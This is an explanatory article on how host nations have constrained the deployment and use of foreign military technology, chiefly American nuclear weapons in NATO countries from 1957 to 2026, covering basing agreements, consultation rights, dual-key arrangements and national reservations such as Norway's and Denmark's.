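# Allied and host-nation objections as a constraint on deploying dangerous military technology

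## What a host nation controls: agreements, consultation and vetoes

A state that wants to keep or use its weapons abroad (the deploying state) usually needs permission to use the land, ports or airspace of another state (the host nation). Host governments have mostly agreed, but they have sometimes refused a weapon outright, or let it in and later forbidden its use in a particular war. Such disputes range from those over the American nuclear weapons sent to members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) after 1957 to the refusals of bases for the war on Iran in 2026.

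The United States is the deploying state in most of these disputes. In *U.S. Overseas Basing*, a report for the US Congress, Nicastro and Tilghman (2024) counted at least 128 American bases in at least 51 countries. In 2024, all of them existed by agreement with the host except Guantánamo Bay in Cuba and the American sites in Syria.

### Why a powerful state needs allied territory

Armed forces need foreign bases mostly for physical reasons. Many aircraft have limited range and endurance, so an air force fighting far from home needs runways near the war and places to refuel on the way. Warships can refuel at sea, but they run out of missiles. An American destroyer has 96 launch cells and an attack submarine typically carries about a dozen missiles, and both must return to a calm port to reload. Even the patrol aircraft that protect carriers from submarines fly from land. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh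 (2016), in *Access Granted*, a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, used these facts to argue that the United States still depends on host nations despite its sea power.

Other needs are less visible. Satellite ground stations and communications sites relay data between the United States and forces on the other side of the world. Radars and missile interceptors must be within range of their targets, and munitions need guarded storage.

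Allied territory also has political value. By keeping forces in a region, Washington signals that it considers events there its own concern, and it can more easily defend an operation as legitimate when other governments support the operation. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that governments dislike being the only one to grant access, because a sole host attracts condemnation at home and abroad and may become a target for retaliation.

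How much a refusal hinders the deploying state depends on its alternatives. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, Macedonia prohibited offensive operations from its territory, so the US Army sent its Task Force Hawk to Albania instead. Replacing a refused site, route or service is called substitution. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh recommend planning for it, because no single country has much leverage if Washington asks several for the same help.

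### The layers of permission

As a sovereign, a government decides which foreign forces may enter its land and airspace, and it keeps title to the land under a foreign base and to the buildings that the foreign country pays for. It can therefore refuse to host foreign forces at all. In March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that France intended to recover the full exercise of its sovereignty, and the last American forces had left by April 1967. Niger's military rulers, who took power in a 2023 coup, cancelled their country's agreement with the United States, which then had to give up two bases.

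Under the United Nations Definition of Aggression, which Chatham House cited in *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), a sovereign state also has a duty not to let another state use its territory for aggression against a third. A host that doubts the legality of an operation therefore has its own legal reason to refuse.

A basing agreement makes a host's general permission specific by stating which forces may use which sites, and for what purposes. Governments usually make these agreements bilaterally, separately from any alliance treaty, under names such as "defence cooperation agreement" or "memorandum of understanding". The host can refuse anything outside the terms, such as a new site or a new use of an existing one. Outsiders cannot always know the terms. In a written answer to Parliament (Ministry of Defence, *USA*, 2026), the British minister Al Carns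 listed three published instruments that govern American use of British bases and added that classified agreements also apply in some areas.

A status-of-forces agreement deals with people more than with weapons. It settles which country's courts try a visiting soldier, who pays for damage, and what papers the visitors carry. NATO's members signed theirs in London in June 1951. The preamble to *Status of Forces Agreement* (1951), as published by the Government of Canada, leaves the decision to send forces, and most of the conditions, to separate arrangements. The host has the first right to try most offences committed off duty, and the visitors' own state has the first right over acts done on duty. Visitors must also respect the host's law, but none of these provisions lets the host refuse weapons such as missiles.

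Grievances over jurisdiction can still grow into opposition to the bases. In 2002, two American soldiers on duty in South Korea, which has its own agreement with the United States, ran over and killed two girls with an armoured vehicle. An American military court cleared the soldiers, and people then protested against both the verdict and the American presence.

Hosting American nuclear weapons also requires a stockpile agreement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, describe this as a bilateral agreement on bringing the weapons into a country, storing and guarding them, keeping custody of them and releasing them for use. The two countries' armed services sign technical agreements under it. The contents of these are secret, but some code names have leaked, such as Toolchest for Germany and Stone Ax for Italy. The host can refuse to let the weapons in,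 and what it can refuse after that depends on the text of the bilateral agreement.

International treaties narrow the choice further. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, in *The prohibition on allowing stationing, installation, or deployment*, explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not formally forbid a country without nuclear weapons from hosting those of a recognised nuclear power, as long as the owner always controls their use. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members from allowing any stationing, so a government that joined it would bind its successors to refuse.

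Countries that host no bases can still refuse permission for overflight or transit. When the United States intervened in Lebanon in 1958, Austria and Switzerland refused to let American aircraft cross their airspace. Countries that do host bases can also withhold permission for a single journey. In 1973 every NATO ally except Portugal refused to let the United States use its air bases to resupply Israel during the Yom Kippur War, though American basing rights in Europe remained secure throughout. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh distinguish peacetime access, the standing right to use a base for routine purposes, from contingency access, the permission to use it for a particular mission. They found that having a permanent base in a country does not make contingency access there more likely.

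### From notification to veto

The weakest right a host can hold is notification, which means the deploying state must tell the host what it is doing but need not wait for a reply. Consultation is stronger because the deploying state must ask for the host's view before it acts, though it still makes the decision itself. If consent is required, the deploying state cannot act until the host agrees, so the host can veto the deployment by withholding consent.

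Diplomats often choose wording that falls between these steps. In a 1952 communiqué, Winston Churchill and President Harry Truman reaffirmed that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments in the light of circumstances at the time. (Okinawa Prefecture in Japan, which also hosts American bases, reproduces the passage.) "Joint decision" sounds as if it requires British consent, but the sentence sets out no procedure, and the reference to circumstances leaves room for argument about a crisis that allows only minutes to decide. In January 2026, 46 members of the House of Commons signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Use of UK bases by the United States and international law* (2026), in which they interpreted the communiqué as requiring explicit British authorisation, a stronger term than Churchill and Truman used.

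Japan's formal rights look weaker. Under notes the two governments exchanged in January 1960, the United States owes Japan "prior consultation" before it launches combat operations from Japanese bases for purposes other than Japan's defence. Yet RAND's *Death by Nemawashi* (2025), a commentary by the political scientist Jeffrey Hornung, treats Tokyo's political approval as something American commanders would have to wait for in a war over Taiwan. *Nemawashi* is the Japanese practice of getting everyone concerned to agree before a decision is made. Hornung expects a prime minister to consult civil servants, the ruling parties and probably local politicians around the bases, and he fears this could take longer than the war allows. The delay could then stop the operation even if the government eventually approved it.

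A formal veto is a legal right to refuse, while a practical veto is the ability to make a refusal or a delay effective. In May 1975, Thailand had a formal veto but not a practical one. The Thai prime minister had expressly forbidden the use of Thai bases to rescue the *Mayaguez*, a seized American merchant ship, but President Gerald Ford ordered the operation from those bases anyway. The rescue succeeded. The Thai public was outraged, and Thailand then declined to renew American basing rights. American forces had to leave and could no longer launch operations from Thai soil.

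A host nation can constrain American plans without refusing a request, because Washington may not ask if it expects a refusal. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that hosts approved 90 per cent of formal American requests for contingency access between 1945 and 2013, but they warn that the figure omits requests Washington never made for this reason. The figure is good evidence that hosts seldom refuse formal requests, but much weaker evidence that they seldom constrain American plans.

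### Positive and negative control: a bomb in Belgium

Control over a nuclear weapon can be positive, meaning the ability to have it used, or negative, meaning the ability to stop it from being used. Kleine Brogel air base in Belgium shows how different countries can hold the two. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the base held 10 to 15 American B61 bombs, in vaults that sink into the concrete floors of the aircraft shelters. An American squadron looks after the bombs and would hand them to the Belgian air force only on orders from its own chain of command. Coded locks prevent anyone without the code from arming them. Belgian pilots would carry the bombs in Belgian aircraft.

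Belgium has no positive control, because it cannot carry out a nuclear attack unless the Americans release the bomb and its code. The United States has negative control because it can withhold both, but it cannot make a Belgian pilot take off. Belgium's negative control covers only its own crews, aircraft and runway, since the Americans could in principle take the bomb away and load it onto one of their own aircraft. At Aviano in Italy, the aircraft are already American, so the Italian government can withhold only the runway and the airspace.

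The same test helps to sort out the boasts of Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus. He has claimed a veto, which would be negative control, over the Russian nuclear weapons that Moscow says it has placed in his country. He has also called them "our weapons" and said that Belarus will use them when necessary, which would be positive control. Kristensen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch them independently, and they find it unclear how much influence Lukashenko has over the deployment.

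### Entrapment and abandonment

Hosts accept weapons for protection and object to them out of fear, often at the same time. The political scientist Glenn Snyder explained why in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), using two concepts he credited to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is the fear that an ally will leave the alliance or fail to help when needed. Entrapment is the fear of being dragged into an ally's conflict over interests that one shares only partly or not at all.

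This is a dilemma because reducing one fear increases the other. A government that backs its ally firmly gives it less reason to leave, but may embolden it and then be tied to the quarrels that follow. Holding back restrains the ally but risks losing it. Snyder added that firmness may also deter or provoke an adversary, while conciliation may calm it or encourage it to push harder. A government therefore has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it, and a message that serves one of these aims can easily undermine another.

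Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in the Cold War than it had been among the European powers before 1914. The United States had its own reasons to contain Soviet power and would have defended Western Europe in any case, while the Europeans had no other protector. Since neither side was likely to desert the other, they could quarrel at little risk, which Snyder considered a major reason that conflict within NATO persisted. By the same logic, a host can object to a weapon fairly safely if it feels sure of its protector, but may keep quiet if it has doubts.

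RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally to behave aggressively and the United States then fought for it. But that finding concerns the strongest member of the alliance. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that a strong state has the means to stay out of an ally's war and a weak one often does not, so weak allies can acutely fear abandonment and entrapment at once.

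American aircraft based in Japan help to protect it from China. Hornung points out that China might attack Japanese cities if those aircraft took off to defend Taiwan. But if Japan refused to let them take off, its alliance with the United States might collapse.

### Four things a host can object to

The 1960 notes ("The World and Japan" Database, 1960) require prior consultation on three matters: major changes in the deployment of American forces into Japan, major changes in their equipment, and combat operations from Japanese bases for purposes other than Japan's defence. These correspond roughly to the presence of a weapon, its type and a particular operation. The consultation clause does not mention a fourth possible subject of dispute, the doctrine for when, where and against what a weapon would be used.

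A government can refuse to host a weapon and still accept most other involvement with it. Finland's president announced in November 2022 that the country would not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. A few months later, the defence ministry said that Finland would join NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies discuss nuclear policy, and could support nuclear operations outside Finland.

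A host nation can also object more narrowly, to a particular type of equipment. Turkey stores an estimated 20 to 30 American nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base but does not let the United States permanently station aircraft there to deliver them. To use the bombs in a crisis, the United States would first have to fly aircraft in or move the bombs elsewhere, which gives Turkey another chance to refuse.

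Hosts have had less say over doctrine. Throughout the early Cold War, NATO allies pressed for assurances that the United States would not use its nuclear weapons without asking them, and Washington maintained that no president would accept a veto. The Athens Guidelines of 1962 promised consultation if time permitted. Later procedures gave "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected, including the country from whose soil the weapons would be used. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that there would be time for such talks during a nuclear exchange.

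A single operation is the easiest thing for a host government to refuse, because it can do so without affecting the alliance or the base. It can also grant part of a request. Saudi Arabia restricted Prince Sultan Air Base to non-lethal operations during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Britain in 2026 authorised only limited defensive strikes on Iranian missile facilities from its bases, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that hosts more often refused requests outright for limited punitive strikes and more often attached restrictions for major wars. They attribute the difference to fear of retaliation, which was often greater with the smaller operation. Governments sometimes revisited their decisions during operations, and those that had granted restricted access were the most likely to change the terms,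 either loosening or tightening them.

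## Accepting or refusing American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, 1957–1963

The heads of government of NATO's 15 members met in Paris from 16 to 19 December 1957, their first meeting at that level since the alliance was founded. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they wanted to make NATO more effective against the problems that Soviet policy was causing. The newest problem was the Soviet rocket that had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October and was also designed to carry a warhead to the United States. The Americans had no intercontinental missile in service, but two intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, were close to completion. With a range of about 2,400 kilometres, these could reach the Soviet Union only from allied territory.

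Time's *The Paris Conference We Arm to Parley* reported that bases for such missiles were the main American concern at the meeting. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, offered missiles to the American general Lauris Norstad, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who would assign them to any member that wanted them and, in his judgement, needed them. Dulles also proposed stockpiling nuclear warheads in Europe. American law kept the warheads in American custody, so allied troops would train on the missiles without warheads and receive the warheads only in a war.

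According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Urges European Acceptance of US* (1957), President Dwight Eisenhower spent an hour on the eve of the summit urging the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, to view the offer more favorably, apparently with some success.

NATO's leaders announced in their *Final Communiqué* (1957) that the alliance would establish stocks of warheads and put intermediate-range missiles at Norstad's disposal. Deployment and the arrangements for use would be decided "in agreement with the states directly concerned". A government could therefore approve the programme in Paris and still refuse the weapons on its own territory.

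### Norway and Denmark: no storage in peacetime

Norway's prime minister, Einar Gerhardsen, told the summit that his country would take neither the warheads nor the missiles. Norway had already declared on 1 February 1949, shortly before it joined NATO, that allies could not station combat forces on its territory in peacetime. In *Innst. 466 S (2025–2026)*, a committee report from the Norwegian parliament, members from three left-wing and green parties cite the historians Kjetil Skogrand and Rolf Tamnes, who saw the nuclear policy as having the same core as the 1949 one.

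Gerhardsen also had to consider his own Labour Party. *Norway and the Struggle for Nuclear Disarmament*, by the anti-nuclear campaigner Grepstad (1981), recounts that the party's 1957 conference unanimously passed a surprise motion from the floor against placing nuclear weapons in Norway. In January 1958 Gerhardsen also told parliament that intermediate-range missiles in Norway would unjustifiably strain relations with the Soviet Union.

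The argument then moved to shorter-range tactical weapons and lasted until 1961. In the spring of that year campaigners collected 223,000 signatures against nuclear weapons, and about 10,000 people marched in Oslo. Labour's conference reaffirmed that nuclear weapons should not be stationed in Norway, but added that the country's constitutional bodies could decide at any time what its security required. A government white paper and the parliamentary debate on it made clear that the policy applied only in peacetime.

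Denmark reached a similar position less openly. *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet* (Søborg Agger and Wolsgård, 2013) reconstructs the events from declassified Danish files. In February 1957 the United States offered Denmark a battalion of Nike anti-aircraft missiles and a battalion of Honest John short-range artillery rockets. Both weapons could carry nuclear warheads. The defence minister, Poul Hansen, accepted them. But with an election due in May, he and the other ministers in charge of security policy told the rest of the government and parliament's foreign policy committee that Denmark had not yet formally accepted.

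After the election the Social Democrats formed a coalition that included the antimilitarist Social Liberal Party. During the negotiations the prime minister, H. C. Hansen, argued that Denmark would be safer without stockpiled warheads except in a war or crisis. The coalition parties agreed to decline them "under the present circumstances", and Hansen used the same words at the December summit to refuse both warheads and intermediate-range missiles.

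Danish officials chose this wording so that they could change course later, and they expected to have to. Denmark built storage for nuclear munitions and agreed to storage for West German forces. Søborg Agger and Wolsgård conclude that domestic politics, above all the need to keep the Social Liberals in government, shaped the policy even more than fear of Soviet retaliation did. They also think that H. C. Hansen would have dropped the reservation if he had seen a clear political advantage in it. The government was less strict about Greenland, where it secretly allowed American nuclear weapons.

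Norway and Denmark lost little by refusing nuclear weapons. Norway had Honest John rockets from 1959 and Denmark also received its missiles, both without warheads. Norway's Labour Party accepted that the policy required more effort on conventional defence. In 1958 and 1959 the United States, NATO, the Danish military and the non-socialist opposition pressed Denmark's Social Democrats so hard that they considered giving way. The members of parliament who cite Skogrand and Tamnes report that NATO's secretary general, Paul-Henri Spaak, and Norwegian officers criticised Norway's ban and wanted the country to store warheads.

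Grepstad doubted that Norway had defied anyone. He pointed out that NATO's supreme commander had announced in 1957 that the alliance did not need intermediate-range missiles in every member state and had no particular reason to put them in Norway or Denmark. He also knew of no evidence that Washington had pressed Norway to store tactical weapons before 1961. He wrote before historians had access to much of the record, and Spaak's criticism suggests that NATO was not indifferent. But his point about the intermediate-range missiles is strong, because the Norwegian and Danish refusals denied the alliance nothing that its commander had asked for.

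Despite the reservations, nuclear weapons could have been used from Norway or Denmark in a war. Allied aircraft could have flown to Norwegian airfields in a crisis, and plans existed for using nuclear weapons on or from Norwegian soil. Danish forces would have received warheads for their missiles, aircraft and artillery if the warheads could be delivered in time. Grepstad called the Norwegian ban largely empty in military terms. But it meant that warheads had to enter the country before anyone could use them from Norwegian soil, and that the government would have to make a new decision to let them in.

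### France: no storage without control

Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in France in June 1958, would not accept a foreign nuclear stockpile on French soil unless France controlled it, and American law did not allow the United States to give up custody. He was willing to have nuclear weapons in France, and his government was building its own.

De Gaulle's refusal affected forces that were already in place. The United States had fighter-bombers at French bases whose wartime task was to deliver nuclear weapons, and they could not do it quickly without bombs nearby. In 1959 Norstad moved about 200 aircraft to bases in West Germany and Britain. The United States bore the cost and disruption of the move, but it kept the aircraft and their mission in Europe because those two allies were willing to take them. De Gaulle kept the weapons out of France but gained no say over their use elsewhere.

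France later accepted American warheads, kept under American custody, for its units stationed in West Germany. De Gaulle's condition therefore applied to French territory, and he was more flexible about French forces abroad.

### Thor and Jupiter: two keys for one missile

Only three allies took the intermediate-range missiles. Britain accepted 60 Thors under a February 1958 agreement, and the Royal Air Force operated them in 20 squadrons of three missiles each. Italy accepted 30 Jupiters in the southern region of Apulia and Turkey accepted 15 near İzmir, both under agreements signed in 1959.

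The missiles came under a dual-key arrangement, meaning that neither the owner nor the host could fire a nuclear-armed missile alone. A Thor launch in England would have gone as follows:

1. The British and American governments would agree to launch, and each would send the order down its own chain of command.
2. A British officer at the launch site would check the order and turn a key to start the countdown. The missile's shelter would roll back, the missile would rise to the vertical, and pumps would fill it with fuel and liquid oxygen.
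3. An American officer at the site, who had received a separate order, would turn a second key to arm the warhead.
4. The countdown would finish and the missile would take off, about 15 minutes after it began.

Each officer could prevent a nuclear launch by not turning a key. Britain therefore had a physical means of blocking a launch as well as a written right, which was more than the 1952 communiqué on British bases had given it. That control covered only the missiles on British soil, and the United States could attack the same targets with many other weapons.

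The host countries had no comparable control over the removal of the missiles. Jupiters stood in the open and took time to fuel, so a Soviet attack could easily destroy them before launch. When President John F. Kennedy's administration considered cancelling the Turkish deployment in 1961, Turkey's government objected, and the deployment went ahead. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy secretly promised Moscow, without asking the Turks, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. The Jupiters were gone from Italy and Turkey by the spring of 1963, and the Thors left Britain the same year.

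### What Bonn, Rome and Ottawa asked for

Most of the weapons that went to Europe were bombs, artillery shells and short-range missiles. The host government held no second key to them, and its influence over their use depended on what it asked for. Declassified records show that at first the West German and Italian governments neither objected to storage nor asked when or how the weapons might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. The West German government later took more interest in their use, mainly through NATO's talks on consultation.

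The Italian government changed its mind while negotiating a formal stockpile agreement in 1961. It now wanted a say in how many weapons came into the country and a promise that they would not be used without its consent. Its agreement on the Jupiters already contained such a promise.

In July 1961 the U.S. State Department (1961) instructed its embassy in Rome to keep any bilateral understanding about using the weapons out of the stockpile agreement. Officials noted that no other ally had such an understanding, and that others might ask for one if they learned of Italy's. They also worried that allies with a right of consent could demand physical controls to enforce it, which might slow NATO's response in an emergency. The embassy was to assure the Italians that they already had a real voice through NATO's procedures.

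By September the American ambassador, Frederick Reinhardt, thought this line was failing. In a telegram that the U.S. State Department (1961) received on the 27th, he reported the Italian view that no sovereign state could ignore how far others were using its territory to store such weapons. The American arguments had convinced no one and had even made the Italians suspect that Washington meant to store more weapons than Italy's defence required.

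Reinhardt reminded his superiors how accommodating Italy had been. It had admitted weapons under informal arrangements, had accepted nuclear weapons at Aviano air base without giving even informal approval, and had never asked how many there were. He also saw that the draft agreement required Italian consent to the location of the stocks, so an uneasy government could sign it and then limit the number of weapons by restricting storage space. He recommended going as far as possible to meet Italian wishes. Norstad agreed that Washington could not legitimately deny Italy's request on the use of the weapons, although he favoured replacing "agreement" with the weaker "consultation".

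Italy obtained a stronger commitment from the United States. On 13 January 1962 the two governments exchanged two sets of notes, reproduced in the U.S. Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962). Under the first set, which covered storage, Norstad would choose the sites in agreement with both countries' military authorities. Americans would keep custody of the weapons and maintain them, while Italian forces would guard them from outside and transport them within Italy. The second set, which officials called the "consent" agreement, required both governments to agree to any decision to use the weapons.

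Italy's success had limits. The two governments would decide whether to agree in light of the circumstances and their duty under the North Atlantic Treaty to help an ally under attack. That duty would have made a refusal hard to defend in a war. They could also review the procedure if NATO adopted common rules. Italy obtained only notification of the number of weapons, through arrangements between the two militaries. But the record supports crediting Italian pressure for the change in Washington's position, since American officials had opposed such an understanding in July and signed one six months later.

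In Canada, a dispute over American nuclear warheads brought down the government. Canada had bought Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, which needed nuclear warheads, but Prime Minister John Diefenbaker put off accepting the warheads while his cabinet quarrelled. In January 1963 the State Department publicly contradicted his account of the negotiations. His government lost a confidence vote within a week, and Lester Pearson, who had promised to honour Canada's commitments, won the election in April.

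Pearson's government signed in August. The Canadian agreement required both governments to authorise use, and to consult where practical before the warheads were released. This qualification allowed for emergencies, because an air defence missile has to be fired within minutes of a bomber appearing. The Italian agreement had no such phrase, though its reference to circumstances could have had a similar effect.

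### Weak custody and the coded lock

The agreements all assumed that Americans controlled the warheads. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for the US Congress, toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs attached and allied pilots ready to fly. At one base the only guard against an unauthorised take-off was a young American sentry with a rifle. The committee reported to Kennedy early in 1961 that this hardly amounted to the custody that American law required.

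Agnew and engineers at the Sandia laboratory proposed putting a lock in the weapon. The Permissive Action Link is a coded lock that interrupts the circuits that arm the warhead, and the bombs at Kleine Brogel now have locks of this kind. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those meant for American units. An ally's crew, or a rogue American one, that seized a bomb would then be unable to detonate it.

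This gave the United States much firmer negative control. The host gained some safety, since its own officers or terrorists could no longer start a nuclear war with a stolen weapon, but it gained no new power to refuse the weapons' use. The lock needed only one code, which the United States held, so it would still open if Washington released a weapon against Italy's wishes.

A host-controlled lock would have given allies the kind of physical control that American officials feared in July 1961, but no ally obtained one for the bombs and shells on its soil. Hosts still had only the control of their own crews and bases, except that Italy also had the promise in the 1962 notes.

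### The Norwegian and Danish policies in 2026

Both Nordic reservations are still in force. Danish ministers have several times interpreted "present circumstances" to mean "in peacetime". That reading became harder to defend in 2025, when parliament considered a defence agreement giving American forces access to Danish bases. According to Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, the agreement ended a 70-year ban on the permanent basing of American troops and equipment.

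The draft notes to the bill had stated that nuclear weapons could not be stationed in Denmark under present circumstances, "that is, in peacetime". The government removed the phrase. In *L 188*, the defence minister, Poulsen (2025), said that the deletion avoided doubts about interpretation and that the agreement did not alter Danish nuclear policy. His speaking notes for a committee hearing three weeks later, the Danish Ministry of Defence's *FM talepapir til FOU L 188 samråd B og C* (2025), raise the question of whether Denmark is now at peace, but answer only that the security situation is historically serious and that the policy stands until someone decides on another. The government promised to involve parliament in any change.

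The question gained practical importance in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a strategy that would allow France to deploy nuclear-capable air forces temporarily in other countries (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). Sweden and Denmark joined talks with France the same day. Their prime ministers declared that this did not change either country's nuclear weapons policy (Kristersson and Frederiksen, 2026, *Udtalelse af Sveriges statsminister Ulf Kristersson og Danmarks statsminister Mette Frederiksen*).

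Norway followed on 27 May, when it also signed a mutual defence agreement with France. In the Norwegian government's *Norway and France sign mutual defence agreement* (2026), Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre repeated the old rule that "there are to be no nuclear weapons on Norwegian soil in peacetime." Norway can therefore discuss how French weapons might protect it while refusing to host them, much as it has relied on American ones since 1949. Norwegian F-35 fighters took part in NATO's nuclear exercise for the first time in 2025, but the armed forces skipped the 2026 exercise in Italy, according to ABC Nyheter's *Norge dropper Natos atomvåpenøvelse* (2026).

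The Norwegian rule has never been written into law. On 3 November 2026 parliament rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. The blogger Teige (2026) gives the vote as 141 to 24 in *Norway's Nuclear Line*. The committee majority had argued in June that the policy was already beyond doubt and that a ban on one type of weapon did not belong in the constitution. The minority wanted the ban there because parliament can otherwise abandon the policy by an ordinary vote, without an election first.

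## West Germany and the plans to use nuclear weapons on its soil

West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, after promising not to make nuclear weapons. The next month, NATO air forces rehearsed a nuclear war over its territory in an exercise called Carte Blanche. About 3,000 aircraft took part, according to the C&E Museum's *1 Air Division*, an account of the Canadian air units in Europe. One of NATO's tactical air forces, with help from the American Strategic Air Command, fought another, and one side stood in for the Soviet Union. West German pilots did not fly because the country's air force was formed only half a year later, according to a history of such exercises by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces.

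In a 1955 NATO war game, the two sides simulated 335 nuclear detonations, 268 of them inside West Germany. Officials estimated that 1.7 million people would have died, according to The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War*. Trench Art's *A 1955 War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into the Nuclear Abyss* adds that 3.5 million would have been wounded. Someone leaked the results to the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

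Accounts of the reaction differ. The National Interest describes a frightened, outraged public and polls showing growing opposition to nuclear weapons. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German work that shares its title with the later protest campaign against nuclear arms, finds that the exercise caused surprisingly little stir despite the press coverage. Both may be right, since people can tell pollsters they oppose a weapon long before they protest against it. Either way, the West German government later accepted American nuclear weapons.

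West Germany accepted a great many nuclear weapons on its soil, all of them in American custody. In late 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a NATO audience that the weapons stored there had more than 5,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), a collection of declassified documents. The following June, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard said he wished the numbers could be made public. The American ambassador replied that people often overlooked that Germany was "the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation with West German chancellor Ludwig Erhard, 'Nuclear Matters'* (1965).

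### What Bonn wanted

West German officials wanted any decision to use nuclear weapons to come quickly. If NATO waited until Soviet armies had driven deep into the country, its weapons would devastate the German interior. Requiring all 15 members to agree could cause that delay. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, reports that Bonn also thought the deterrent would be less credible if several countries could block its use. Bonn therefore saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington, provided that Washington listened to Bonn first.

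The two governments also disagreed about what the weapons were for. Secretary of State William Rogers (1969) explained the difference to President Richard Nixon in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*. Americans called nuclear weapons for European battlefields tactical, but the people who lived there saw them as strategic. The Europeans wanted NATO to threaten early nuclear use, so that Moscow would fear an American strike on the Soviet Union and never attack. The Americans also wanted to deter an attack, but they wanted to limit the damage and the risk of escalation if one came, so they favoured larger conventional forces and a later resort to nuclear weapons.

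Bonn thus had reason both to want nuclear weapons used early and to fear their use. Over two decades it sought a say in when and where NATO would fire them, rather than asking the United States to remove them.

### What the allies obtained, 1962–1986

The Athens Guidelines, which NATO's ministers approved in May 1962, distinguished three kinds of Soviet attack. After a nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited". The allies "anticipated" consultation after a large conventional attack. They agreed that a decision to use nuclear weapons would be subject to prior consultation in the North Atlantic Council, where all members sit, only if conventional forces could not hold a smaller or more ambiguous attack. The United States and Britain also promised to consult the Council about nuclear use anywhere in the world, if time permitted.

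The guidelines committed Washington to asking for its allies' views in some circumstances, but never to waiting for their agreement. They also contained no procedure, and General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that July that nobody had ever officially defined how the Council would reach a decision. The commanders were no clearer. General Norstad, the supreme commander, believed that the Council would decide once the president had released the weapons to him. When asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, his successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

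Washington next tried to satisfy the allies by proposing a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear missiles under joint NATO control, but the members could not agree on who would run it or how to override an American veto. NATO turned to consultation instead and created the Nuclear Planning Group, made up of defence ministers, in December 1966. In early 1969 the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and Greece, Belgium and Denmark held rotating ones.

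The group required Washington to explain and discuss its nuclear policy in far more detail than before. It planned policy in peacetime and had no substantive part in wartime decisions. Rogers reported that none of its early studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its nuclear stockpile in Europe without destroying most of the continent. The ministers concluded that using nuclear weapons first was not necessarily in NATO's interest, but they refused to renounce first use because they thought doing so would weaken deterrence.

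The question became more urgent for Bonn in 1967, when NATO adopted the strategy of flexible response. NATO would try to stop an invasion with conventional forces. If that failed, it would fire a limited number of nuclear weapons, and only later, if necessary, launch a massive strike on the Soviet Union. The limited strikes would hit targets at sea, in NATO countries or in the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, but not in the Soviet Union itself. Many of the strikes on land would probably have hit East or West Germany.

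In November 1967 Bonn proposed that the United States should need its consent for any "selective", or limited, use of the nuclear weapons in West Germany. It also wanted to confirm any order from NATO's supreme commander for German units to fire such weapons. President Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger exchanged letters on the subject in September 1968. The United States agreed to consult Bonn before selective use of weapons deployed on German soil, but not to seek its consent, and the two governments decided to set up a hot line for these consultations. The understanding gave Bonn no say in a decision for all-out nuclear war.

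Washington kept this understanding secret even from Britain, which had one of its own. When the West German defence minister, Helmut Schmidt, told his British counterpart about it in 1969, American officials were dismayed. As with Italy's consent agreement, secrecy made it harder for other hosts to ask for the same terms.

Bonn had also raised the matter in NATO as a whole. In April 1967 it insisted that host countries should have "special influence" on decisions about nuclear use. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of three groups of countries:

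- those on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons
- those that supplied the warheads
- those that supplied or manned the aircraft, missiles or guns

West Germany qualified for special weight as a host and as an operator of delivery systems. The United States also qualified, because it supplied the warheads. Nobody settled how much influence special weight gave a country, or what would happen if two countries that had it disagreed.

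The smaller members wanted something firmer. In the summer of 1968 NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, sent all member governments a questionnaire asking who could start a consultation, who would take part and who would decide. The Americans chose not to answer it. Canadian and British representatives suggested letting the Council veto nuclear use even after the president had released the weapons. The Americans opposed this outright, arguing that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of communication. In January 1969 the American ambassador to NATO, Harlan Cleveland, told the allies that "consultation is Presidential business".

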